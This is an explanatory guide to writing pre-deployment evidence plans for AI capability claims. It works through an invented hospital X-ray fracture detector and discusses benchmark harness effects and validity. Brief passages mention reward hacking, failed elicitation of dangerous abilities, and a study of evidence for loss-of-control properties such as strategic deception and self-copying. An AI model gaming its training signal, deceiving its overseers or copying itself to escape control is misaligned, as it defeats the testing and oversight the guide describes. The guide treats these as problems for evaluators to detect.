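# Evidence plans for AI capability claims before deployment

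## What an evidence plan is

An evidence plan is a document, written before an AI system is deployed, that sets out the evidence needed for each claim about the system, the activities that will produce that evidence, and the gaps that remain. A claim here is a statement about the system that can turn out true or false and on which a deployment decision depends. "The software flags nine fractures in ten at this hospital" is a claim, but "The software is powerful" is not, because no result would oblige anyone to withdraw it. Much of the early work is replacing vague statements with testable ones.

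The evidence can come from benchmark runs, simulations, user studies, field trials or deliberate attacks. Some evidence does not come from tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes expert judgement, for places where test data are incomplete, and "mechanistic" evidence, which explains the model's behaviour.

An evidence plan commits its authors, before any results exist, to what they will look for and what would count as success. The results themselves go in a test report. Without that commitment, people can decide after the fact that a disappointing result is acceptable.

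### An invented example

Consider an urgent-care department that takes 20,000 limb X-rays a year. The department is an invention, and so are its vendor and all its figures. One X-ray in 10 shows a fracture, which makes 2,000 fractures a year, and a fifth of the X-rays are of children. Clinicians working alone miss 8% of fractures, or 160 a year. The vendor offers an AI that flags suspected fractures, and the decision to buy rests on five claims:

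- C1: the AI alone flags at least 90% of fractures in this department.
- C2: it does so for children too.
- C3: clinicians using the AI miss 5% of fractures, not 8%.
- C4: altered or corrupted images do not silently suppress flags.
- C5: all of this holds after the vendor updates the software.

The department would be paying for C3, the claim that it would miss 100 fractures a year instead of 160. Unlike the other claims, C5 concerns software that does not exist yet, so no test before purchase can show whether it is true. The plan can only record this gap and state what must happen when an update arrives.

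### Who writes it, who reads it and when

No single party knows enough to write the plan alone. According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards agency, a model's developer understands the model deeply but seldom learns how resellers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight.

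US defence programmes give this job to a team. Under the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), the programme manager sets up the team while still working out how to acquire the system. The Defense Acquisition University's guidance page, *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, lists systems engineers, testers, users, intelligence staff and certifying authorities among the members.

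The plan is written mainly for whoever must make the decision it informs. The final version normally has to reach the approving official at least 30 days before that decision, and operational testing cannot begin until the official has approved the strategy and its projected funding. The team then revises the strategy for each later decision.

Vendors also read the plan, and they read it earlier. The Department of Defense requires an early version in its requests for proposals because the contract has to guarantee testers the contractor's test plans before testing begins, access to its facilities, and a record of the data used to train any AI component. A hospital has far less bargaining power than the Pentagon, but the X-ray department's clinical lead could still draft a plan with a radiologist and the staff who run the imaging network, and send it to the vendor before anyone signs a contract.

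### The model, the system and its use

People use "the AI" to mean a trained model, the product built around it, or that product in use. In the X-ray example, the model takes an image and returns a score. The system also includes the software that fetches images from the hospital's archive, the cut-off score above which a flag appears, and the screen that shows the flag. Use also involves clinicians, with their habits, workload and opinions of the software.

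A model can meet its specification and still make the system unusable. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that samples the air for chemical agents. If the contract rewards only a high probability of detecting an attack, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and false alarms will rise, possibly until nobody can use the device. C1 has the same weakness, because a model that flagged all 20,000 X-rays would satisfy it.

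A system can also be safer than its model. In a design called runtime assurance, a monitor watches the model and hands control to a simpler, more dependable alternative when an input looks unfamiliar. Testers then need to check things that a benchmark run on the model doesn't cover: whether the monitor detects trouble in time, whether the handover works, and, if the alternative is a person, whether fatigue or inattention gets in the way.

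The X-ray example shows why the step from system to use is even harder. Suppose C1 holds exactly, so the AI fails to flag 200 of the year's 2,000 fractures. By itself, it does worse than the clinicians, who miss 160.

If clinicians read every image as carefully as before and accept every correct flag, and if their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will miss 8% of the 200 unflagged fractures, or 16. If instead the AI misses the same faint fractures that clinicians miss, the total stays at 160 and the department gains nothing. If clinicians trust the flags so much that they stop looking at unflagged images, they will miss all 200, which is worse than having no AI. All three outcomes are consistent with the same result for C1. C3's figure of 100 lies between these extremes, and only evidence about clinicians at work can show whether it is right.

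The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, similarly distinguishes AI as a component, AI as a stand-alone system, and a "joint cognitive system", in which a person and a machine, such as a pilot and an aircraft, do a task that neither could do alone. Testers can examine a component in isolation, but they have to test the people and machine in a joint system together. The committee warns that mismatches between human and computer abilities are subtle and hard to simulate.

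NIST separates verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks it against its intended use. A vendor can supply the evidence for verification, but validation requires knowledge of the use and its context, so the X-ray department cannot leave it to the vendor.

### Documents that already do this job

"Evidence plan" is not a standard term, but several fields have documents that serve much of the same purpose. The most elaborate is the test and evaluation strategy used in US defence programmes. It describes the mission and the system, the test events, and the people, sites and money the tests require. A table called the decision support key matches the test events to the decisions they inform. A separate section covers risks and limitations, which must be quantified where possible and paired with a mitigation. A companion manual, the Department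 of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The strategy shows which results will be available before each decision, but it does not argue why those results together would justify approval.

Safety engineers begin with the argument, which they set out in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the field's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers are supposed to maintain one from the start of development until the system is retired. It does not have to show that the system is useful, so a fracture detector that neither harmed nor helped anyone could have a good safety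 case. A safety case can also become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already wanted to do.

Feakins and colleagues fear this outcome for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that research on safety cases for these models mostly concerns justifications that developers assemble after training, when the remaining question is whether to release. They contrast this with aerospace, where the case for an aircraft rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are one step among many. The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more basic objection, that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case does involve collecting evidence, throughout development. Both sides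 therefore want developers to start collecting evidence well before the release decision, and an evidence plan can organise that work whether or not anyone later writes a full safety case.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance on health technologies for the National Health Service in England, writes its plans at a different point, when it conditionally recommends a technology that looks promising but has little evidence behind it. NICE's *A new approach to evidence generation for medical and digital health technologies* describes these plans. Each one identifies the evidence gaps that stand between conditional and routine use, and proposes ways to close them without overburdening patients and staff. A panel drafts the plan with input from the company, then consults registries, funders, clinicians and patient groups. NICE has written plans for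 fracture-detection software, among other technologies. The plan is an outline, not a research protocol or a contract, and it does not commit NICE to lead the work. The company has to turn it into a study and find partners and money, and some patients may encounter the technology before the study has results.

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the UK government's shared framework for testing AI in public services, is the loosest of these documents. It covers systems from rule-based software to autonomous agents, and stages from planning to monitoring after launch. During planning, teams record target values, such as a maximum error rate or a response time, to test against later. Departments choose these values themselves and may adapt the rest of the framework. It is explicitly not a checklist or a rigid standard, and it does not replace legal requirements.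 A department could therefore follow it and still set a target too lenient to protect people.

The UK framework and NIST use "testing" and "evaluation" differently. In the UK framework, "testing" covers the whole system and "evaluation" covers the model. NIST uses "evaluation" as the umbrella term and treats testing as one method of evaluation.

### Why AI makes early planning harder

Conventional testing relies heavily on inferring what happens between test points. An aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly within its limits, and engineers know in advance where it will not, such as near the speed of sound. A modest number of well-chosen tests therefore supports conclusions about untested conditions. The Department of Defense guidebook names five features of machine learning, in which a model learns from examples, that weaken this reasoning. For test purposes, the Department regards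 AI that follows hand-written rules as "just software".

The first problem is unpredictable output. A model's errors often follow no known statistical distribution, and a good average can hide a terrible worst case. Planners therefore need separate evidence for each. They can measure the average with ordinary designed experiments, but they need to look for the worst case with a search in which each test guides the choice of the next. Testing is harder still when a model is sensitive to small changes in input. The model may fail at scattered points well inside its normal range, and testers may be unable to reproduce an input exactly enough to see a failure twice. In the X-ray department, a slightly different exposure setting might remove a flag.

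The third feature is opacity. Testers often cannot tell whether a model reached a right answer for a sound reason, and when they can't, they have little basis for expecting it to get the next one right. Models are also hard to inspect because they have so many parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Vision models can have hundreds of millions and language models billions, and most of these values have no plain meaning to a tester.

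Finally, a model depends in complicated ways on its training data. Testing on images that closely resemble the training images shows little about how the model handles unfamiliar conditions, and failures on wildly different images may be uninformative. If few of the vendor's training images came from children, C2 is in doubt even if C1 holds.

The Department of Defense concludes that testers should join a project early. A design is hard to change late in development, and realistic trials of the complete system are too expensive to cover every condition. Early on, testers can ask whether suitable data exist, whether the training objective matches the mission, and which parts of the design will be under the most strain in operation. They can catch "reward hacking", in which a model learns to score well on its training signal without doing the intended task. They can also ask for instruments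 that record how the system reaches its decisions, which developers will probably not supply unless the contract requires them.

The same guidebook contains a valid objection to planning early. Developers train several models before they find a satisfactory one, and evaluation criteria that a contract fixes too soon can hinder that search. So a plan for a system still in development should settle early which claims matter and what access the testers will have, but leave the exact pass marks until shortly before each test. The X-ray department can set its pass marks now because it is evaluating a finished product. It also has good reason to ask for the vendor's training-data records and for notice of updates while the vendor still wants the sale.

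## Turning what a system is said to do into testable claims

The five claims about the invented X-ray software did not come from its vendor. Suppose the vendor's brochure said only that the software "finds fractures as well as a specialist". The clinical lead could not tell which specialist or which fractures the vendor meant, or how large a gap in performance "as well as" allows, so no test result would clearly contradict the claim. Tightening the wording would help a little, but the department will get better claims by starting from its own decision rather than from the brochure.

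### From the decision down to sub-claims

The X-ray department has to decide whether to buy the software, and its aim would be to miss fewer fractures. The evidence plan therefore starts with the top claim, the statement that would have to be true for buying to be the right choice. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's digital and AI office and two research organisations, gives the top claim a general form: within its defined scope, the system will do what it is meant to do, bring no unacceptable risks, and keep this up for as long as it is in service. For the X-ray department, that might become: "With this software, our clinicians will miss 100 fractures a year instead of 160, without new harms that cancel the gain, for as long as we use it."

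No single test can check that sentence, so the next step is to ask what would have to be true for each phrase to hold. The department's patients include children, so the software has to work for them too (C2). The promised outcome is C3. "Without new harms" covers many things, one of which is that a damaged or doctored image might lose its flag without anyone noticing (C4). "For as long as we use it" has to cover the vendor's updates (C5). C1, the software's performance on its own, is not part of the top claim and is included only as a reason to expect C3.

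A sub-claim needs no further splitting once two people who disagree about the purchase would agree on which results support it and which count against it. "The software is safe for children" does not meet this standard, but "the software flags at least 90% of fractures in children's X-rays" nearly does.

Splitting can also miss failures that none of the pieces covers. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that two teams examine separately. The security testers look for familiar software weaknesses, and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither team considers a doctored sensor signal that makes the robot move dangerously, so both report good results even though the robot is unsafe.

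Anyone writing a plan should therefore check whether all the sub-claims could be true while the top claim is false. This is possible with C1 to C5. About 18,000 of the department's X-rays show no fracture, and if the software flagged a tenth of them, it would raise 1,800 false alarms a year, as many as its correct flags if C1 holds exactly. Clinicians might then spend their time checking healthy limbs, or stop paying attention to flags. The simplest fix is to add a limit on false flags to C1.

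The framework gives only limited help with this. Kapusta and colleagues make defining claims the fifth of eight preparatory steps, after describing the need and the system, which fits the advice to start from the decision. They deliberately leave methods and pass marks to each team, and they acknowledge that the process needs more detail before programmes can apply it.

### The argument between the evidence and the claim

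Safety engineers distinguish between evidence, claims and arguments, which people tend to confuse. Suppose the X-ray department tries the software on 500 fractures and it flags 460 of them, or 92%. That result is evidence for the claim, C1. The argument is the set of reasons for thinking that the result supports the claim: the 500 fractures came from this department's own patients, specialists decided which X-rays showed a fracture, and the department tested the same version that is on sale. Any of these reasons could be false. Authors often omit them because they seem obvious, but once written down, each can become a sub-claim with its own evidence.

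An argument can also fail when every piece of evidence is sound. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives a hypothetical case from legal research. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the relevant documents come with the question, and lawyers who follow a written review procedure catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research product. These results do not establish that the reviewed memos will be nearly free of errors. If the product fails to find a case that settles the question on 20% of requests, and the procedure does not require the lawyers to look for missing cases, one memo in five is defective even though both percentages are correct. The benchmark questions involved no searching and the review study counted only invented citations, so neither measured this failure.

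Vendors advertised legal-research tools as "hallucination-free" on the grounds that the tools drew on an authoritative database. Reynolds cites a preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, on more than 17% of queries to the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools. The vendors had based their claim about the tools' output on how one component worked, and had published no measurements to support it.

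Comparing what the two studies measured would reveal a mismatch like that one, but it would not reveal another kind of failure. Suppose several products face the same requests, those with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and reviewers catch 90% of the defects on average. Suppose also that the high-scoring products mostly fail by omitting a case, which is hard to notice, while the low-scoring ones mostly invent citations, which any reviewer spots. The 90% average then overstates how well review works for the products with the highest benchmark scores.

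In symbols, let B be the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo. The prediction someone wants is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B), summed over the possible drafts D.

The review study gives P(Z | D), which does not condition on the benchmark score B. It can safely replace P(Z | D, B) only if, once the state of the draft D is known, the benchmark score adds no information about the review outcome Z.

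The step from C1 to C3 has the same form. The share of fractures that the department misses is the share the software leaves unflagged, times the share of those that clinicians also miss, plus the share it flags, times the share of those flags that clinicians wrongly overrule. If C1 holds exactly and clinicians accept every correct flag, C3 works out as

5% = 10% × 50% + 90% × 0%.

Clinicians have to find at least half of the fractures that the software did not flag, or 68% if they overrule 2% of the correct flags. They find 92% of fractures overall, but this does not show that they can find enough of the unflagged ones, which may be fainter.

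The department could avoid the calculation by watching clinicians work with the software and counting the fractures they miss. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study takes the place of the earlier result instead of extending it, and considers it often the better choice. C1 would still be worth testing, because the test is cheaper and comes earlier, and because the result for C1 helps to explain why C3 failed, if it does. Agreement between studies can also mislead, because studies that share the same images or the same scorer are not independent confirmations.

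### What a testable claim has to name

Reynolds identifies mismatches between studies by describing each one in five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. For example, a benchmark may evaluate a bare model, while a deployment study may evaluate the same model connected to a database, with a lawyer checking its output. The label "legal tasks" fits both studies, but the object field shows that they evaluate different things.

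Several groups have listed what a claim or a measurement should state. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* gives the shortest template, the amount of a concept in a population of instances. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for deciding whether to deploy AI agents, adds the test method, the acceptance criterion, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's identity, such as its name and version, from its operating context, such as its settings, tools and computation limit.

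Put together, these lists give about eight parts. The table fills them in for C1.

| Part of the claim | C1, written out |
|---|---|
| System version and setup | The release on offer, at the cut-off score the department will use, reading images from the department's own archive |
| Task | Flag limb X-rays that show a fracture |
| Users | None, since the software works alone |
| Conditions | Every limb X-ray taken in ordinary working weeks, including badly positioned ones |
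| Comparator | None, since 90% is a fixed mark |
| Measure | Share of fractures flagged, and share of normal X-rays flagged, with two radiologists deciding which is which |
| Acceptance threshold | At least 90% of fractures, with a ceiling on false flags that the clinicians set |
| Uncertainty | Either the measured share or the low end of its margin of error must reach 90%; the department chooses before the test |

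The choice in the last row can change whether a result supports C1. A result of 460 out of 500 is 92%, and allowing for chance, the true figure probably lies between about 89% and 94%. This supports C1 if only the measured share has to reach 90%, but not if the low end of the range has to reach it. The stricter rule needs a larger test, so the department has to choose the rule before it fixes the size of the test.

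A threshold should come from the argument, too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim can be invalid even when the property is measured perfectly, if the cut-off does not fit the use. In the X-ray department, 90% is reasonable because clinicians then need to find half of the unflagged fractures. If the software flagged only 80%, it would leave 400 fractures unflagged, and clinicians would have to find 300 of them to reach the same total. The department therefore cannot judge its pass mark for C1 without some view of how its staff will behave.

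### Why the setup belongs in the claim

An AI model's test score depends on the test setup as well as the model, though people often quote it as if it described the model alone. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, but only with a special test setup, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, quoted that month by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

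The setups differ in the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the previous version of the model, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one.

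Even those two figures are not quite comparable, because the model scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower level. At maximum effort in both runs, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and the adapted run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. At low effort, the gap was far wider, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%. A claim that named the harness but not the effort setting would therefore still be ambiguous.

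ARC Prize treats both harnesses as legitimate and now reports their results separately, with labels. The standard harness measures how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the adapted one measures how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, which is about its older GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI defends an adapted setup by arguing that it matches how the company trains its models and runs them in its own products. That is a good reason for customers of those products to care about the adapted score, but it would be the wrong score to rely on for a company that plans to use the model through its own bare interface.

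The X-ray software could have a gap of this kind without anyone noticing. The vendor might have tested it on original images when the hospital's archive compresses them, or used a lower cut-off score than the hospital will. In either case, the vendor's result would be for a different setup from the one the department would run.

### Whether the test supports the claim

A claim can name all eight parts and still not be supported by a good result. Whether the result supports the claim is a question of validity, a term from educational and psychological testing. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that validity belongs to the inference from a score to a claim, not to the test itself, so one test can support some claims but not others. In their example, solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is reasonable evidence that a system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra,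 but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

One approach is to ask first whether the claim is about a criterion, which testers can measure directly, or a construct, an abstract quality such as reasoning that they can only infer. The next step is to separate five forms of validity.

Content validity is the extent to which a test covers what is claimed. A set of X-rays with plenty of wrists and ankles but hardly any elbows would barely test part of C1, however good the score. Similarly, GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, may leave out whole subfields even though experts wrote the questions.

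External validity is whether a result holds in other settings, such as a hospital with different machines and patients. It is a known weakness of AI that reads X-rays. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites work showing that predictions from X-rays varied between sites, a sign that a model may rely on features of the hospital instead of the disease. Randomly splitting one hospital's images into training and test sets would not reveal this, because both sets would contain the same hospital-specific features.

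Criterion validity matters when testers use one measurement to predict another. An olympiad score has criterion validity for linear algebra if systems with higher scores answer more of the textbook questions correctly. To show the same for the vendor's test set, someone would have to compare several products or versions and check that those with higher scores leave hospitals with fewer missed fractures. A single product's score cannot establish that relationship.

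Construct validity is the hardest to establish, because there is nothing to check the result against directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual approach with mathematics benchmarks. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together and be distinguishable from scores on tests of something else, so a high score on one test is not enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra's benchmark score of 99.9% to declare the era of artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize, which built the benchmark, declined to make that claim because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

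Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on a test's results. If the X-ray department judged its clinicians by how often they agreed with the flags, the clinicians would have a reason to stop overruling wrong flags, and the measurement would weaken the human check it was meant to protect.

How much effort each form of validity needs depends on the claim. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, coverage and transfer to other settings always need checking, but criterion and construct validity are trivially satisfied if testers directly measure what the claim is about. C1 looks like such a case, since the department can count flagged fractures.

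Mukundan and colleagues are more demanding. They argue that even a narrow prediction needs a justified measurement, because a label may record something other than what people take it to mean. The X-ray department example supports them. Suppose that, to save money, the department uses its clinicians' original reports as the record of which X-rays showed fractures. Those reports list only 1,840 of the year's 2,000 fractures, because clinicians missed 160. If the software misses 200 fractures, including the same 160, it will appear to miss only 40 of 1,840. It will score 97.8% when it actually found 90% of the fractures, and any software that does find the 160 will have them counted as false alarms. This is why the table includes two radiologists.

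Research suggests that plan authors should expect gaps in published benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. More than three quarters of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. About a third of the papers compared the models with people, and just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of the papers cannot tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

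These percentages are approximate. The papers appeared no later than 2024, and when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. The papers' use of statistics fell far enough short of good practice that some disagreement would not change the finding. Bean and colleagues also give an example of a test that looks sound but is unrepresentative. The American maths exam AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles awkward numbers.

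For readers short on time, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief based on the work of Salaudeen and colleagues, reduces checking a claim to three questions: what exactly the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the test matches the claim.

### Claims of ability, improvement and inability

The kind of claim determines what evidence can settle it. C1 and C2 are claims of ability, that is, claims that the software does something at a stated rate. Testers support such a claim by sampling the right cases and counting successes.

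C3 is a claim of improvement, so its test depends on the comparator. The department has to compare clinicians who use the software with similar clinicians who don't, in the same working conditions, and count missed fractures the same way for both groups. Comparisons of AI models often break this rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the official harness as 7.8%. Comparing that with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% would credit the new model with a gain that came partly from the adapted harness. The fair comparison is with 62.7%, which still shows a very large improvement.

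A claim that a system is "better than humans" needs the same care. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Leaving out the people who gave up presumably makes the baseline harder to beat, and a baseline of expert players would be harder still. In another trial, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code while it played. ARC Prize warned against comparing those results with the human ones because the people had no such tools.

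An apparent improvement can also be an artefact of the measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of outcomes that cover only the part of a job that AI makes easier, and of scores that rise because AI-assisted work is longer or more fluent. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence that evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them. In the X-ray department, faster reading or longer reports might count as improvements, but neither would be evidence for or against C3.

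C4 is an inability claim, since it amounts to a claim that nobody can make a flag disappear unnoticed by altering an image. Developers also make inability claims about far more dangerous things, for instance that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack. One success refutes such a claim, but failures show only that these testers, using these methods, did not succeed. An inability claim therefore also needs evidence that the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out, work that evaluators call elicitation.

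GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how easily a test can fail to elicit what a model can do. OpenAI traced part of the model's trouble to the test harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each step and cut material from conversations that grew too long instead of summarising it. OpenAI reported that changing both features tripled the score. Anyone who had concluded from the low score that the model could not learn such games would have mistaken the harness's effects for a limit of the model. On a puzzle benchmark, that mistake produces a wrong ranking, but in a test of dangerous abilities it could lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back.

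For each inability claim, a plan should record the system's version and settings, the tools and computing budget, the number of attempts, the testers' skill, and whether they had switched off any safeguards. The testers should also check that the task is possible, because a score of zero on an impossible task is uninformative. ARC-AGI-3 meets this condition because people can solve every game in it. The claim is best worded as a statement that testers with this much skill, time and access did not succeed. The decision-maker can then judge whether a real attacker would try harder. Such evidence goes out of date quickly as people find better ways to use the same model.

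For some abilities the evidence may never be good. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties that could let an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They rated the studies on content, construct and external validity, following Salaudeen and colleagues. None scored highly on external validity, and the two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control as only "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. They argue that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties realistically, and that the resulting lack of evidence would not show whether the ability exists. Their ratings are partly subjective and cover systems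 available up to mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the problem with realistic testing still applies to newer models.

C4 is easier to support than most inability claims because it allows an altered image to lose its flag as long as the loss is not silent. The vendor could satisfy the claim by having the software display "cannot read this image", which is much less demanding than reading every damaged image correctly.

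### What the vendor's sentence hid

The department can now see what "finds fractures as well as a specialist" leaves out. The claim could refer to the software working alone (C1) or to clinicians working with it (C3), and it doesn't specify which patients it covers. If the vendor tested mostly adults, the claim could be true on average but false for children, who account for a fifth of the X-rays (C2). It applies to the version the vendor tested, not later ones (C5), and it doesn't cover damaged or doctored images (C4) or false alarms.

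The phrase "a specialist" leaves out the most detail. The department's clinicians are not necessarily specialists, and the specialists in the vendor's study may have read images on good screens with no patients waiting, or without the notes and physical examination available to the department's clinicians. "As well as" could mean that the software scored the same, or that the study was too small to detect a difference. The clinical lead could email the vendor to ask for these details, along with the software version, the cut-off score and the study's method for deciding which X-rays showed a fracture.

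Even with good answers, the department could not base the purchase on the sentence, because its truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for C3. Software could match a specialist exactly and still be no help if it missed the same fractures as the clinicians. It could also fall well short of a specialist, flagging only 80% of fractures, and meet C3 if clinicians accepted its correct flags and found three quarters of the fractures it left unflagged. They might well do so if the software tended to miss the obvious fractures and catch the faint ones. A vendor has little reason to advertise software like that, but it might be the better choice for the department.

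## Mapping claims to tests, studies and decisions

To turn its five testable claims into a plan, the X-ray department still has to settle who will test each one, when, at what cost, and which decision depends on the result. A claim-evidence matrix puts the answers in one table, with claims as rows and evidence activities as columns. Each cell holds a short note on what the activity can show about the claim. The matrix is filled in before testing starts, so a full cell means that evidence is expected, not that the claim has passed.

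### Starting from the decisions

Beers (2024), in *Decision-Supporting Capability Evaluation throughout the Capability Development Lifecycle*, recommends that planners of US defence programmes first list the decisions ahead, then the capabilities that the decision-makers need to know about, and only then the events that could supply the data. Planners might otherwise start with tests that the vendor has already run or that the department knows how to run. Beers considers the list of decisions the hardest part. For each one, planners have to state what someone must decide, when, and what that person needs to know.

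The invented X-ray department decides in week 12 whether clinicians may use the software in a supervised pilot, in week 28 whether to buy it, and after that whether to install each update. The purchase decision depends on all five claims. The pilot decision depends on C1, C2 and C4, because the flags will affect real patients' care during the pilot. It can't depend on C3, because the pilot is partly meant to test that claim. To decide on an update, the department reassesses C1 to C4 for the new version.

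The next step is to choose the measures. A claim may need more than one, and C1 needs one for correct flags and another for false flags. C4 needs the share of damaged or altered images that lose their flag without an on-screen warning. C3 needs the share of fractures that clinicians miss with and without the software. Radiologists have to supply the true answers, so every activity that tests C3 will take some of their time.

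The department chooses activities only at this point, and gives each an owner, a date and a cost. The owner should be one person, who will notice if the work slips. The date has to fall well before the decision. Department of Defense Manual 5000.100, on test strategies, tells programmes to leave time between tests to correct faults, and time after them for analysis, reporting and review. The pilot therefore ends in week 24, four weeks before the purchase decision.

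### The X-ray department's matrix

The department is considering six activities (all figures are invented). The vendor has a study of 2,400 adults' X-rays from two other hospitals. The department can run the software on 5,000 of its own past X-rays while two radiologists read the same images without seeing the flags or the original reports. It can add the year's remaining 3,000 children's X-rays, and its network staff can deliberately damage or alter copies of images. Ten clinicians can each read 200 past images twice, with and without flags. In the 12-week pilot, two radiologists check all of the roughly 4,600 X-rays afterwards.

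| | Vendor's study | Past X-rays | More children's X-rays | Altered images | Reading study | Supervised pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: AI flags 90% of fractures | Weak support, from other hospitals | Main test, about 500 fractures | | | | Repeat on live images, about 460 fractures |
| C2: it does so for children | | About 100 fractures | Main test, about 300 more | | | About 90 fractures |
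| C3: clinicians miss 5%, not 8% | | What clinicians miss now | | | Same clinicians with and without flags, in a quiet room | What clinicians miss with the AI on a normal shift |
| C4: altered images do not silently lose flags | | | | Main test | | |
| C5: all this holds after updates | | | | | | |
| Owner | Clinical lead | Radiologist | Radiologist | Network manager | Clinical lead | Clinical lead |
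| Result due | Week 2 | Week 6 | Week 10 | Week 6 | Week 10 | Week 26 |
| Cost | None | $33,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $31,000 |

The empty row is C5, the claim about future versions, which is a gap in this plan. How to handle that gap is a separate decision, but anyone who reads the table will see it before signing the contract.

An empty column represents an unnecessary test. For example, if the vendor offers to measure how much faster clinicians read with the software, that column would be blank because none of the five claims concerns speed, and the department should decline the offer. If the finance director objects that speed is half the reason for buying, the plan is missing a claim, and the department should add a sixth row.

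C4 depends on a single activity, so if the network staff damage images in ways that never happen in practice, the department has no other evidence for the claim. C1 has more support, with three full cells, but two of them depend on the same two radiologists. If both radiologists overlook the same faint fractures, the test on past X-rays and the pilot will be wrong in the same direction, which is the problem Reynolds describes with studies that share a scorer. The vendor's study is worth keeping because it used other readers, even though its patients came from elsewhere.

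The notes in the cells matter more than the number of cells filled. None of the three activities for C3 fully tests it, though ticks in place of notes would make it look as well supported as C1. The past X-rays provide only half of the comparison, and the reading study takes place away from the queue of patients. The pilot compares two seasons, which may differ in weather, staff and injuries. If C3 is true, clinicians should miss about 23 of the pilot's 460 fractures instead of 37, a gap small enough for those differences to hide.

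Relying on one column for several claims is also a risk. The test on past X-rays provides evidence for three claims and supplies the images for the reading study, so delaying it would hold up most of the plan. Radiologists' reading accounts for $84,000 of the $96,000 total, so their time is the first thing to secure.

### The US integrated decision support key

The closest official counterpart to this table is the integrated decision support key, part of the test strategy for a US defence programme. It dates from 2020. Before that, according to Beers, developmental and operational testers kept separate frameworks. Developmental testers check a design against its technical requirements, and operational testers check whether troops can carry out a mission with the system. The key joined the two frameworks and added the decisions that evidence from both kinds of testing was meant to inform.

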